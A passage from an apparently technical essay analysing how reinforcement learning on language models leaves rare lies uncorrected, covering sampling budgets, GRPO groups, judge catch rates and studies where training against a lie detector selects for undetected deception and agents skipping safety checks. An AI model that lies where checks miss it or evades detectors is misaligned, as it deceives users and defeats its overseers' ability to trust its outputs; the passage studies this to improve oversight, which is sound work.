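With more outputs, the safe learning rate can be much lower. Lattimore's *Lyapunov Analysis* covers k outputs that start out equally likely and have rewards between 0 and 1. It proves logarithmic cumulative regret over n samples if the learning rate is at most

Δ_min² / (120 × Δ_max × log(nk))

where Δ_min and Δ_max are the smallest and largest gaps between the best output and a worse one. The main step in the proof shows that, at such a small learning rate, the best output's logit almost certainly never falls more than 1 below the logit of any worse output. The honest answer therefore never becomes rare relative to the others, and the obstacle from the previous subsection doesn't arise.

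This guarantee is useful only for very long runs. With ten outputs, a smallest gap of 0.1 and a largest gap of 1, the permitted learning rate is around 0.000005. At that rate, the regret bound exceeds the loss from choosing the worst output every time for any run shorter than about 100 million samples.

Lattimore's *Diffusion Analysis* shows that the low learning rate isn't just an artefact of the proof. The customer's question about encrypted backups might have an honest answer, an evasive answer that gets slightly less reward, and many nonsense answers that get far less. At first the average reward is low, so both sensible answers have large advantages and their logits rise. The difference between their rewards is too small to matter at this stage, but noise gives one of them a small lead. The policy samples that answer more often, so its logit rises faster and its lead grows. By the time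 the nonsense answers have negligible probability, one of the sensible answers has nearly all the probability, and it may be the evasive one.

For the continuous-time version of the algorithm, Lattimore proves that if the learning rate is above a constant times Δ², where Δ is the gap between the two best outputs, the policy has a substantial chance of settling on the second-best for the rest of the run. For a gap of 0.01, that threshold is a constant times 0.0001. When the policy settles this way, cumulative regret grows in proportion to the number of samples. The proof uses a number of outputs that grows with the logarithm of the run's length. In simulations, the ordinary algorithm behaved the same way with a gap of 0.002, though this appeared to require more than three outputs.

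The low learning rate matters mainly at the start, while the best outputs are still close together. Lattimore suggests that the algorithm could raise the rate sharply once the best output has built up a lead, which would eliminate the remaining errors faster. But the algorithm doesn't know which output is best, so it can't observe that lead directly.

### A bound on logits is not a floor on probabilities

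Both of Lattimore's papers use a lemma that puts a lower limit on an output's logit, but not on its probability. For small enough learning rates, the logit stays above −log(n/δ) throughout a run of n samples, except with probability at most δ. With n = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.01, the limit is about −18.4. The exponential of −18.4 is about one in 100 million, which is easy to mistake for a lower limit on the lie's probability.

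An output's probability depends on the other logits as well as its own. In these papers the logits always sum to zero, so at least one is zero or higher, and the softmax denominator is at least one. An output's probability is therefore at most the exponential of its logit, and it can be much smaller. With two outputs, if a lie has a logit of −18.4, the honest answer has a logit of +18.4, and the lie's probability is about 10⁻¹⁶. With ten outputs, if all nine bad ones were at the limit of −18.4, each would have a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁰.

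Lattimore's regret proofs use the lemma to limit how far the best logit can rise. The logits sum to zero, so a limit on how far the bad ones can fall also limits the best one. The reason to expect lies to persist is instead the 1/t decline in the expected updates, which describes typical training with small steps. A single run can end up above or below it.

### Which results apply to neural networks?

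The limit on how fast total error can fall also applies to neural networks, with a different constant. As the previous section showed, the expected update is at most 2ηRB, where B is the largest gradient of any response's log-probability. For small steps, one update raises the average reward by about η times the squared length of the policy gradient, so the increase is at most about 4ηB²R². Regret therefore falls no faster than about 1/(4ηB²t) in the long run. This bound applies to regret averaged over all training prompts, and it holds only if B stays bounded during training.

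The limit does not determine the rate for an individual lie, because correcting other errors also changes the lie's probability. The elimination-time formula is therefore a baseline for what direct pressure alone would achieve, and its numbers do not apply when those other corrections also have an effect.

The upper bounds apply less well to language models, where K is the number of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ responses of 100 tokens, so a bound of 5K²/t is useless. The bound with c is more informative because a pretrained model doesn't start with all responses equally likely. If honest answers have at least half the probability throughout training, this bound is 20/t, though its proof still assumes independent logits.

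Without that assumption, training may not converge at all. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) studies a case between a table and a neural network. Each output has a fixed list of features, and its logit is a weighted sum of them, with the same weights for all outputs. Under certain conditions on the features, the results for tables still hold, including the 1/t rate at a small learning rate and convergence at any constant learning rate. One condition is that some choice of weights ranks the outputs in the same order as their rewards.

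When the conditions fail, training can get stuck on the wrong output permanently. Lin and colleagues give an example with only two features and four outputs, worth 9, 8, 7 and 6. The best and second-best outputs depend on the same feature in opposite directions. Moving from the second-best to the best would take the weights through a region where the two worst outputs are more likely and the average reward is lower. Policy gradient moves the weights in the direction that raises average reward, so from some starting points it never crosses that region, even with exact gradients. The features in a neural network change during training, so we can't tell from these conditions whether a given language model would get stuck in this way.

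## What happens when a training run never samples the output?

Training penalises a lie only if the model tells it during the run. The expected updates derived so far are averages over all possible runs, including those in which the model tells the lie, but a developer usually does only one run. If the lie is rare enough, the model will probably never tell it in that run, and the lie's probability will change only as a side effect of training on other answers.

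### The chance of missing a lie

Suppose that the model tells the lie with probability p on every prompt, and that training draws N answers in total. N is the sampling budget. Each answer avoids the lie with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all N of them do is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−Np)

The approximation works because the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. The product Np is the expected number of lies in the run.

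If p is 3/N, the run misses the lie with probability e⁻³, or about 5%. That chance rises to 37% at p = 1/N and 90% at p = 0.1/N. Statisticians use the same figure in reverse. If an event hasn't happened in N trials, they can be 95% confident that its probability is below about 3/N.

For example, a run of 200 steps with 512 sampled answers per step produces 102,400 answers. The last column of the table shows how many lies the model would tell in a billion answers after that run if training left p unchanged.

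| p | Expected lies in training | Chance of sampling none | Expected lies in a billion answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10.2 | 0.004% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.02 | 36% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.10 | 90% | 1,000 |

A billion answers is a realistic number, because people query language models billions of times a day (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*).

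The bottom row also shows that the average can be far from what happens in any one run. With the earlier settings (η = 0.05, Δ = 1 and one answer per update), p is expected to fall by about 1% over the whole run. But nine runs out of ten never sample the lie and barely change p. Most of the others sample it once, which lowers p by about 10%. With a learning rate 50 times larger, sampling the lie once would cut p by a factor of about 150, but nine runs out of ten would still barely change p. Without a baseline, updates on honest answers lower p by about 1% even in a run that never samples the lie, but this makes little practical difference for a lie this rare.

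### How many answers do real runs sample?

Two technical reports on openly released models give enough detail to repeat the calculation. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the model R1-Zero on mathematics, coding and logic problems. Over 10,400 training steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question, the model produced about 5.3 million answers.

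DeepSeek also trained R1, a version meant to be helpful and harmless in general conversation. It used general instructions and preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps of R1's final stage. If those steps also had 512 answers each, the total was 204,800 answers, some of which were still to reasoning problems.

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Its settings imply 768,000 answers for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and 230,400 for the 7-billion-parameter model that answers without long reasoning.

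| Run | Answers (N) | 3/N | Misses a 1-in-100,000 lie | Misses a 1-in-a-million lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, last 400 steps | 204,800 | 1 in 68,000 | 13% | 81% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 230,400 | 1 in 77,000 | 10% | 79% |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 768,000 | 1 in 256,000 | 0.05% | 46% |
| R1-Zero | 5,324,800 | 1 in 1.8 million | under 0.01% | 0.5% |

R1-Zero sampled many answers, but its rewards covered only whether the final answer was correct and in the right format. A customer's question about encrypted backups would fall under the general instructions used in R1's last 400 steps, and a run of that size has about a four-in-five chance of never sampling a one-in-a-million lie. More steps would improve the odds of sampling it, but DeepSeek found that longer training on the preference-based reward may lead to reward hacking, in which the policy exploits flaws in the reward. These runs date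 from 2025, and newer ones may be much larger. Sampling ten times as many answers lowers the 3/N limit by a factor of ten.

A low sampling temperature can also make training less likely to sample a rare lie. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so a value below 1 makes rare outputs even rarer. DeepSeek used 0.7 in R1's final stage. In the two-output example, a lie that comes up once in 10,000 answers at temperature 1 comes up only about once in 520,000 at 0.7. Training could easily miss it, and anyone who later ran the model at temperature 1 would get it about 50 times as often.

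All these figures assume that the judge recognises every lie the model tells. A sampled lie that nobody catches earns no penalty either.

### Groups with identical rewards

Many of the answers a run samples have no effect on the policy. Both reports used GRPO or a variant of it, where the baseline is the average reward for a group of answers to the same prompt. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update.

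*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that when rewards are 0 or 1, the size of GRPO's update for a prompt is exactly the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update is largest when half the answers are right and zero when they all earn the same reward. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that it is zero even if every answer in the group is unsafe. Only a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from a reference model, still acts on such a group, and some developers leave it out.

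Suppose lies earn 0 and honest answers earn 1. The probability that a group is uninformative is then

(1 − p)^G + p^G

which *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives for right and wrong answers. The first term covers groups without a lie, and the second covers groups that consist entirely of lies. With p at 1 in 10,000 and groups of eight, 99.92% of groups are uninformative.

A budget of N answers makes N/G groups, so the expected number of groups that contain the lie is

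(N/G) × [1 − (1 − p)^G]

When Gp is small, the bracket is close to Gp and the expression is close to Np, so group size hardly matters for a lie that is equally rare on every prompt. At p = 1 in 10,000, the 102,400 answers in the example contain about ten lies, and nearly all fall in separate groups, whether the groups have eight answers or 64. Group size matters when lies cluster on a few prompts. If the model lies half the time on those prompts, a group of 64 answers contains about 32 lies but still counts as one group.

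Uninformative groups are common even on ordinary tasks. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports that 59% of 16,882 training steps produced groups with identical rewards in a run on mathematics problems with groups of eight. The share rose from 54% early in training to 62% late. Models get mathematics problems wrong far more often than once in 10,000 answers, so a reward that penalised only a lie that rare would leave a much larger share of groups without effect.

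Olmo 3 removed such groups and kept sampling prompts until each batch was full of informative ones. The model therefore wrote more answers than the table counts, and its real chance of missing a rare lie was somewhat lower. But if a one-in-a-million lie were the only reason for rewards to differ, the model would have to write about a million answers for each informative group, and even more for a rarer lie. In practice, rewards also differ because some answers are clearer or more accurate than others, so the batch fills up with groups that contain no information about the lie.

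### How many informative groups does training need?

The most detailed evidence comes from the opposite problem, teaching a model a good action that it rarely tries. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games in a text-based puzzle world. To leave a room, the player has to get past obstacles such as a locked chest, on which the player can use a key or a hammer. The key normally works four times out of five, but for one chest in 20 the lock has changed and only the hammer works.

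If the key fails, the cause might be bad luck or a changed lock. The chance that the lock has changed is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. The best strategy is to try the key twice and switch to the hammer if both attempts fail.

The researchers wrote all the games, so they could control how often the model saw this switch. In some sets of games the player switched in one of every 23 decisions after two failures, and in others in only one of every 23,000. They then trained each model with GRPO for 200 steps of 512 attempts, the same budget as in the example above. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if the player left the room in time and 0 otherwise. The games had nine pairs of obstacles and tools, which the researchers call rules. They counted a run as having taken off if the model learned to switch for more than half of these rules.

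Most runs learned either every rule or none. Of 210 runs at different levels of rarity, 138 learned no rule, 53 learned all nine, and 19 ended up in between. When the switch had appeared in one of every 23 decisions, 21 of 30 runs began learning the rules. When it had appeared in at most one in 232, none of 90 runs did. In those 90 runs, training kept rewarding the key because the key usually works, and this made the rare switch even rarer, cutting its probability by a quarter to a half.

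#### Predicting which runs take off

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that they could predict take-off from the expected number of successful groups alone, where a successful group has at least one attempt that switches to the other tool and wins. They calculated this number before training by applying the formula for groups to each problem, with p replaced by the untrained model's chance of a winning switch. Over 400 runs, about 35 expected successful groups gave even odds of taking off. With 10, about one run in ten took off, and with 80, about nine in ten.

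The number of successful attempts was a worse predictor. With groups of 256, only one of ten runs took off, compared with nine of ten for groups of 4 or 16 on the same budget. This is probably because a budget of 102,400 attempts covers only 400 problems when each group has 256 attempts, and the lock has changed in about 20 of them. The expected number of successful groups was therefore at most about 20, however many attempts succeeded within each one. When the same 400 problems were shown eight times, all ten runs took off.

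A larger budget also let the model learn a switch that had looked impossible to learn. This switch had appeared in one of 232 decisions, and the researchers did 20 more runs with four or eight times the budget. The formula predicted that the model would learn the switch in 15.1 of those runs, and it did in 15.

Another result goes against the reasoning from the tabular setting. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the nine rules, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. The researchers attribute this to a general habit of trying the other tool once the usual one fails, which the model learned from its successes on the other rules and applied to this one.

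The figure of 35 is specific to this puzzle world. Lower learning rates required two to three times as many successful groups, and a strong KL penalty required about one and a half times as many. The researchers tested only GRPO, and their largest model had 85 million parameters. They also looked at a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, but it didn't play whole games reliably enough to train.

#### Does this apply to lies?

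The experiment rewarded rare good actions. Extending its findings to penalties for rare bad actions is an inference, and only some of the findings apply.

The need for informative groups does carry over, because it follows from GRPO's formula. GRPO can't penalize lying in a group that contains no lies, just as it can't reward switching in a group where no switch wins.

The threshold of 35 does not apply to penalised lies. Rewarding an action makes the model try it more often and earn more rewards, which is probably why runs either improve rapidly or make no progress. A lie becomes less common as it is penalised, so its frequency should follow the slow 1/t decline without suddenly dropping to zero.

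The rare switch lost a quarter to a half of its probability, which suggests that rewarding common honest answers can make a lie less likely even if training never samples it. But halving the probability of a one-in-a-million lie still leaves about 500 lies in a billion answers.

Generalisation could help much more. If training penalises enough common lies, the model may learn a general habit of honesty that also covers lies it has never told. The puzzle experiment shows that such transfer is possible, but its nine rules all had the same structure. A lie that depends on unusual circumstances might have less in common with the lies that training penalises.

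### Spread thinly or concentrated on a few prompts

So far p has been the same on every prompt, but the average can also be low because the model tells a lie often on very few prompts. With an average of one in a million, for example, the model could tell the lie at that rate on every prompt, or half the time on two prompts in a million and never on the rest. The table compares these two cases for the 102,400-answer run with groups of eight, assuming that training draws its prompts from the same mix that users send.

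| | Runs that sample no lie | Lies in a billion answers | Risk for a user with a triggering prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread thinly | 90% | 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| Concentrated | 97.5% | 1,000 | 1 in 2 |

Training is more likely to miss the concentrated lie because it draws only 12,800 prompts, and none of the eight answers to a harmless prompt will contain the lie. If the model always lied on the triggering prompts, drawing one of them still wouldn't help, because all eight answers would earn the same low reward.

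The concentrated lie is easier to fix once the developer knows which prompts trigger it. If the developer adds one of them to the training set, a group of eight responses to that prompt contains both lies and honest answers more than 99% of the time. No choice of prompts makes the thinly spread lie easier to sample.

If a lie is specific to one question, the chance of sampling it depends on the number of answers to that question, not on the total budget N. R1-Zero went through its training questions 1.6 times with 16 answers each time, or about 26 answers per question. By the 3/N rule, with 26 as N, such a lie may go unseen if it appears in fewer than about one in nine answers to its question. A run of 5.3 million answers can therefore miss lies that are fairly common on the questions where they occur, and it depends on generalisation to correct them.

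### Forecasting rare behaviours

Whether a model's rare failures are thin or concentrated is something researchers can measure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define the elicitation probability of a query as the probability that a sampled answer to that query shows a given behaviour. It is the p of this argument for one particular prompt. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ and each gets one answer, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is

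1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The probability that a model produces a given behaviour varies enormously between prompts. Angell and colleagues asked five safety-trained models 313 harmful questions and sampled 10,000 answers to each. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the questions, but at least one of its 10,000 samples was harmful for 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. The researchers also had another model reword the questions without trying to trick the models. Phi-4 had an estimated probability of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but 19% for one rewording. The study used harmful requests rather than questions that invite lies, but it shows that a behaviour can look negligible on one prompt and be common on a near-copy.

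Jones and colleagues try to predict the highest elicitation probability among many future queries from a much smaller test set. They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores in the test set. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the highest scores increase linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten scores and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

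In terms of p, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log₁₀ p by the same factor. Suppose that the top 1% of queries have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the top 0.1% at least 10⁻⁴. The value of −log₁₀ p has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. Applying that factor again gives a forecast of about 2.7 for the worst query in 10,000, or a probability of one in 460, and about 1.8 for the worst in 100,000, or one in 60. A test of 1,000 queries could therefore predict a serious failure at a larger scale even if it produced no bad answers.

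The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Overall, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, rising to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. But the errors could be large, averaging 1.7 orders of magnitude.

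In most of these tests, the behaviour was one fixed harmful sentence, so the researchers could calculate its probability directly from the model's token probabilities. This avoids the sampling limit, but it works only for an output that someone can write down in advance, and it leaves out every other wording of the same instructions. In a smaller test that sampled complete answers, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would have an elicitation probability above one half. For all the forecasts, the researchers assumed that future queries would come from the same source as the test queries.

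The method works best when failures are concentrated on certain prompts. If a lie is equally rare on every prompt, the worst query is no worse than the average one, and there is no trend to extend. Testers then have to measure the small probability directly, and ordinary sampling has the same limits in testing as in training. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a check in which a new model rewrites its predecessor's answers in past conversations. OpenAI doesn't expect the check to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and says a million samples would probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million conversations. By the formula, the chance of missing it is 90%.

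Angell and colleagues get further with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Estimating these probabilities doesn't change the original model, but a developer could also sample bad answers deliberately and train against them. Both uses require a judge that recognises bad answers, and Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful answers that escape detection.

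## What if a lie is penalised only when it is caught?

A low catch rate slows training in the same way as a low probability of lying. If the judge catches one lie in ten and the other nine get the same reward as the truth, eliminating the lie takes ten times as long. If uncaught lies are rewarded more than the truth, training makes the lie more common whenever the catch rate is below a break-even point. Catch rates also differ from lie to lie, so training can remove the lies that the judge catches and leave the others.

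### The effective reward gap

Let q be the catch rate, the probability that the judge detects and penalises a lie once the model has told it. Suppose that a caught lie earns C less than the honest answer, and an uncaught lie earns exactly as much. The lie then costs the model C with probability q and nothing otherwise, so its effective reward gap is

Δ = qC

The expected update depends only on average rewards, so the earlier formulas still hold with this gap. When p is small, the lie's log-odds fall by about 2ηpqC per update, and the elimination time for a threshold ε is about 1/(2ηqCε), so halving the catch rate doubles the elimination time.

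A judge that misses a lie may also prefer it to the truth, for example because it is better news. If an uncaught lie earns B more than the honest answer, the gap becomes

Δ = qC − (1 − q)B

which is positive only if q is above the break-even catch rate

B/(B + C)

Below that rate, the lie earns more reward than the truth on average, so training reinforces the lie. The table shows how many updates it takes to reduce a lie's probability from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, with C = 1 and η = 0.05.

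| Catch rate | Uncaught lies earn the same as the truth | Uncaught lies earn 0.1 more |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| 50% | 18,000 | 20,000 |
| 10% | 90,000 | 900,000 |
| 5% | 180,000 | never, because the lie grows |

In the last column, the break-even catch rate is about 9%. A judge that catches 10% of lies is only just above that rate, so a bonus of 0.1 makes elimination ten times slower.

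A rare lie also becomes more frequent only slowly when training favours it, because the factor p shrinks updates in both directions. At a 5% catch rate, a lie that starts at 1 in 10,000 answers takes about 2.2 million updates to reach half of all answers. For about 99% of those updates it stays below 1 in 100, so a developer would get little warning.

Judges also make the opposite mistake of penalising honest answers. If they do this at rate f, and uncaught lies earn no bonus, the gap is (q − f)C. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the same result for GRPO, where the probability of a wrong answer falls at a rate proportional to q − f. By their analysis, when q is above f, a checker's errors only slow training. When the two are equal, the model learns nothing, and when f is larger, wrong answers come to dominate. They flipped rewards at random while training a 3-billion-parameter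 model to write Python programs, and the model switched from learning to unlearning where the formula predicted.

The formula is less reliable for other models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards for 40% of the questions were flipped, compared with 76% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, where q − f is 0.4 and the formula predicts only slower learning.

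### Ten lies and one penalty

Suppose a run samples 102,400 answers (N), the model lies in 1 of every 10,000 (p), and the judge catches a tenth of the lies (q). On average the model tells about ten lies and the judge catches one. The chance that the judge catches none is e^(−Npq), or about 36%. A run of this size has the same chance of never sampling a lie that is ten times rarer.

With C = 1 and η = 0.05, the one penalty lowers the lie's log-odds by about 0.1, making the lie roughly 10% rarer. If each uncaught lie receives 0.1 more reward than the truth, the nine uncaught lies raise the log-odds by about 0.01 each, which cancels nearly all of the penalty's effect. In the 36% of runs where the judge catches nothing, the lie becomes slightly more common.

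With GRPO, the ten lies fall in about ten different groups. If uncaught lies earn the same as honest answers, nine of those groups have identical rewards and contribute nothing.

### Penalties that lose in the average

Something similar happens with agents that skip a safety check and are rarely penalised for it. Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, trained three language models to carry out harmless requests with software tools. An agent could act at once or first check for a hidden hazard, which slightly reduced its reward every time. On SafeTask, their benchmark of 1,295 simulated business tasks, the hazard was present in about 12% of episodes, and acting directly then usually caused irreversible damage. On a second benchmark, CAPE-Bench, the hazard rate was 10%. The hazard rate here corresponds to the rate at which lies are caught.

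They first isolated the problem in a choice between two options. The safe option always gave a reward of 0.6. The risky one gave 1.3 nine times out of ten and −1.5 otherwise, for an average of 1.02. By the formula above, the break-even rate is 0.7/(0.7 + 2.1), or 25%, so a 10% chance of the bad outcome is far too low to discourage the risk. A softmax policy trained with GRPO learned to choose the risky option.

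The language models behaved the same way. Before training, Qwen3-8B caused harm in 92% of hazardous episodes on SafeTask and 31% on CAPE-Bench. After GRPO, it did so in nearly 100% on SafeTask and 86% on CAPE-Bench. The other two models also got worse on both benchmarks. But GRPO was working as intended, since the researchers had set the penalty for checking so that acting directly would earn more reward on average.

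#### Raising the penalty

With raw rewards, a larger penalty lowers the break-even rate. Multiplying the −1.5 penalty by four would lower the risky option's average to 0.57, just below the safe option's. GRPO weakens this effect because it divides the advantages in each group by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Dong and colleagues prove that as the penalty grows, the advantage of a single violation in a group of G approaches −√(G − 1), so further increases eventually make no difference. When they multiplied the penalties by eight, the models still caused harm in 94% to 96% of hazardous episodes on SafeTask.

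The same arithmetic changes the break-even rate for rare lies. Suppose seven honest answers in a group of eight earn the same reward and the eighth answer is a lie. The lie's advantage is −√7 if the judge catches it and +√7 if it goes uncaught and earns any bonus. The sizes of the penalty and the bonus don't affect the advantage, so the judge has to catch more than half of such lies for training to discourage them on average. This threshold is less exact in real groups, where the honest answers earn different rewards.

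#### Giving bad outcomes more weight

Dong and colleagues propose an alternative, tail-aware post-training, which gives exponentially more weight to the lowest rewards in each group. In the two-option example, applying this weighting to raw rewards at the strength used in their experiments would lower the break-even rate from 25% to about 1%. For Qwen3-8B, the method cut harm in hazardous episodes to zero on CAPE-Bench, but only to 67% on SafeTask. It still needs some lies to be penalised, because a lie that the judge never catches doesn't appear among the low rewards.

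### Why an average catch rate misleads

The agents in those tasks could not know whether a hazard was present before checking, so the risk did not depend on how they took the shortcut. Lies differ much more in how likely they are to be caught. A customer can check a quoted price, but may have no way to find out whether a company encrypts its backups.

Suppose a model tells two lies, each in 1 of every 200 answers. The judge always catches the first and never catches the second, so the second earns the same reward as the truth. The average catch rate is 50%. Training pushes the second lie down only indirectly, so its log-probability falls half as fast as the first lie's. The table shows the result after about 200,000 updates with C = 1 and η = 0.05.

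| | At the start | After 200,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Lie that the judge always catches | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Lie that the judge never catches | 1 in 200 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Both together | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,800 |
| Average catch rate | 50% | 9% |

If the judge had instead caught each lie half the time, the total would have fallen to about 1 in 7,600. An average catch rate measured before training therefore overstates how well training will work, because the lies that remain are mostly ones the judge misses.

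A small bonus makes the outcome much worse. If the second lie gets 0.1 more reward than the truth, it becomes the highest-reward answer and eventually displaces the honest one. It still becomes rarer at first, falling from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 400, because the honest answer is gaining so quickly at the expense of the first lie. The second lie starts to grow once the first is only about a fifth as common. The developer would get no warning from the average catch rate, which starts well above the 9% break-even rate, or from the overall rate of lying, which declines for a while.

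#### Experiments with faulty checkers

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested how different kinds of checker error affect training. They trained models of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters on sums with decimal numbers and built errors into the checker. Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. Errors that followed a pattern could do much more damage. When the checker passed every answer that contained a certain keyword, accuracy levelled off early for one keyword and fell almost to zero for another.

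The outcome depended mainly on how common the pattern was at the start and whether answers containing it tended to be right. Patterns that were rare and tended to appear in wrong answers became even rarer and did no harm, although the checker always rewarded them. This fits the tabular calculation, in which a rare output gets little direct reinforcement and becomes less likely as correct answers become more likely.

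One of their comparisons shows that a checker with a lower error rate can produce a less accurate model. The original checker accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right one, whether too high or too low. The researchers then changed it to accept only those on one side. The changed checker made fewer mistakes at the start of training, but the models trained with it finished less accurate, especially the larger one. The researchers suggest that the one-sided errors taught the models to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

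Using an exact checker occasionally helped, but how often it was needed depended on the error. Where accuracy had levelled off, using it on one step in ten prevented most of the damage. Where accuracy had collapsed, one step in ten only slowed the collapse, and the researchers had to use it on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the rewarded pattern and learned to combine it with correct answers.

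These researchers chose the errors, whereas *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) looks at errors that occur naturally, in tests that let some faulty programs through. It reports that training did not make such programs more common in any of three model families. Their share drifted down in one family, and in the other two it stayed flat even when training lasted twice as long. The uncaught errors persisted without increasing, much like an uncaught lie that earns no bonus.

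The catch rate can also fall because the model improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. They point out that almost all published error rates come from fixed sets of answers, whereas in training the answers keep changing.

### Training against a lie detector

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) is the most direct test of selection for uncaught lies. Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations in which the model has information it might have an incentive to hide, such as a record of its own mistake. Each conversation has a truthful answer and a deceptive one. They counted an answer as deceptive only if the information in the conversation directly contradicted it.

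The lie detector was a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of the language model. The researchers trained it on 5% of the conversations and used it to help label most of the rest. The set-up imitates a company whose cheap labellers prefer lies they don't notice and whose expensive reviewers look only at the answers the detector flags. A truthful answer scored 1, an uncaught lie 2 and a caught lie −1.

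A lie that the detector catches with probability q therefore earns 2 − 3q on average, which is less than the truth earns whenever q is above one third. At a catch rate of 70%, lying earns −0.1 on average, so a policy that told average lies would earn much more by telling the truth.

The researchers turned these values into simulated preferences, trained a reward model on them, and used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against the reward model. With detectors that caught more than 90% of lies, the trained models were mostly honest. But once the catch rate fell below about 70–75%, the share of deceptive answers jumped to over 85%.

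That threshold is about twice the break-even rate for raw rewards, and well above the 50% that applies to rare lies in GRPO groups. Selection can explain the gap where the average catch rate cannot. The detector caught 70% of the lies in the dataset, but the model could tell different ones. Training reinforced whichever of the model's own sampled answers scored well, which moved it toward lies that the detector missed. After training with a detector that had caught 57% of lies, 93% of the model's answers were deceptive, and almost all of them stayed below the detector's threshold.

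The detector still rated many of those answers as more suspicious than honest ones. A stricter threshold would have caught more of them but also raised more false alarms.

#### What the reward model knows

The detector was not used during reinforcement learning. It affected only the labels, from which the reward model had to learn which lies went unpunished. When the detector caught nearly every lie, the labelled data contained few unpunished ones to learn from. Honesty at high catch rates may therefore depend partly on the reward model not having learned which lies escape punishment.

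The researchers tested this with a second reward model that learned directly from the assigned values instead of from noisy preferences. It was better at recognising uncaught lies, and the policy became honest only when the detector caught more than about 75% of lies. For the ordinary reward model, they reported a threshold of about 60% in the same comparison, somewhat lower than in their main results. They expect larger models to learn from fewer examples, which would raise the required catch rate further.

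#### The KL penalty

The KL penalty, whose strength is β, also kept some of these models honest, because the reference model in this experiment seldom lied. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, but when β was below 0.05, about 90% of answers were lies that passed the detector. With a detector that caught about 90% of lies, β made much less difference.

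Such a penalty helps only if the reference model is honest, and it also limits the changes that developers want. Cundy and Gleave doubt it would be practical for the largest models, because developers of reasoning models have been using lower and lower values of β.

#### Training without the model's own samples

The researchers also used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers. With the same labels, deception stayed below 25% at realistic catch rates and rose gradually as the detector got worse. Weakening the KL penalty made no significant difference.

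DPO does not sample from the model during training, so the model cannot produce a new lie and be rewarded for it. On-policy sampling makes corrections rare when lies are rare, and it also helps a model find the lies that nobody corrects. But Cundy and Gleave note that on-policy methods usually produce better models.

Random spot checks also avoid selection, because the wording of a lie doesn't affect whether it is drawn for review. The catch rate is therefore the same for every lie that a reviewer can recognise. With rewards of 2, 1 and −1, however, reviewers would have to check more than a third of all answers to make honesty more rewarding than lying. Cundy and Gleave calculate that when lies are uncommon, a detector can achieve this with fewer expensive reviews, as long as the model does not learn to evade it.

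#### How far the result extends

The lies in this experiment were common from the start. The original Llama model gave deceptive answers to about 22% of the test questions before any of this training, and each GRPO run sampled 150,000 answers. The experiment shows which way selection pushes, but not how quickly it would affect a lie that starts at 1 in 10,000.

### Concentration or growth in a blind spot

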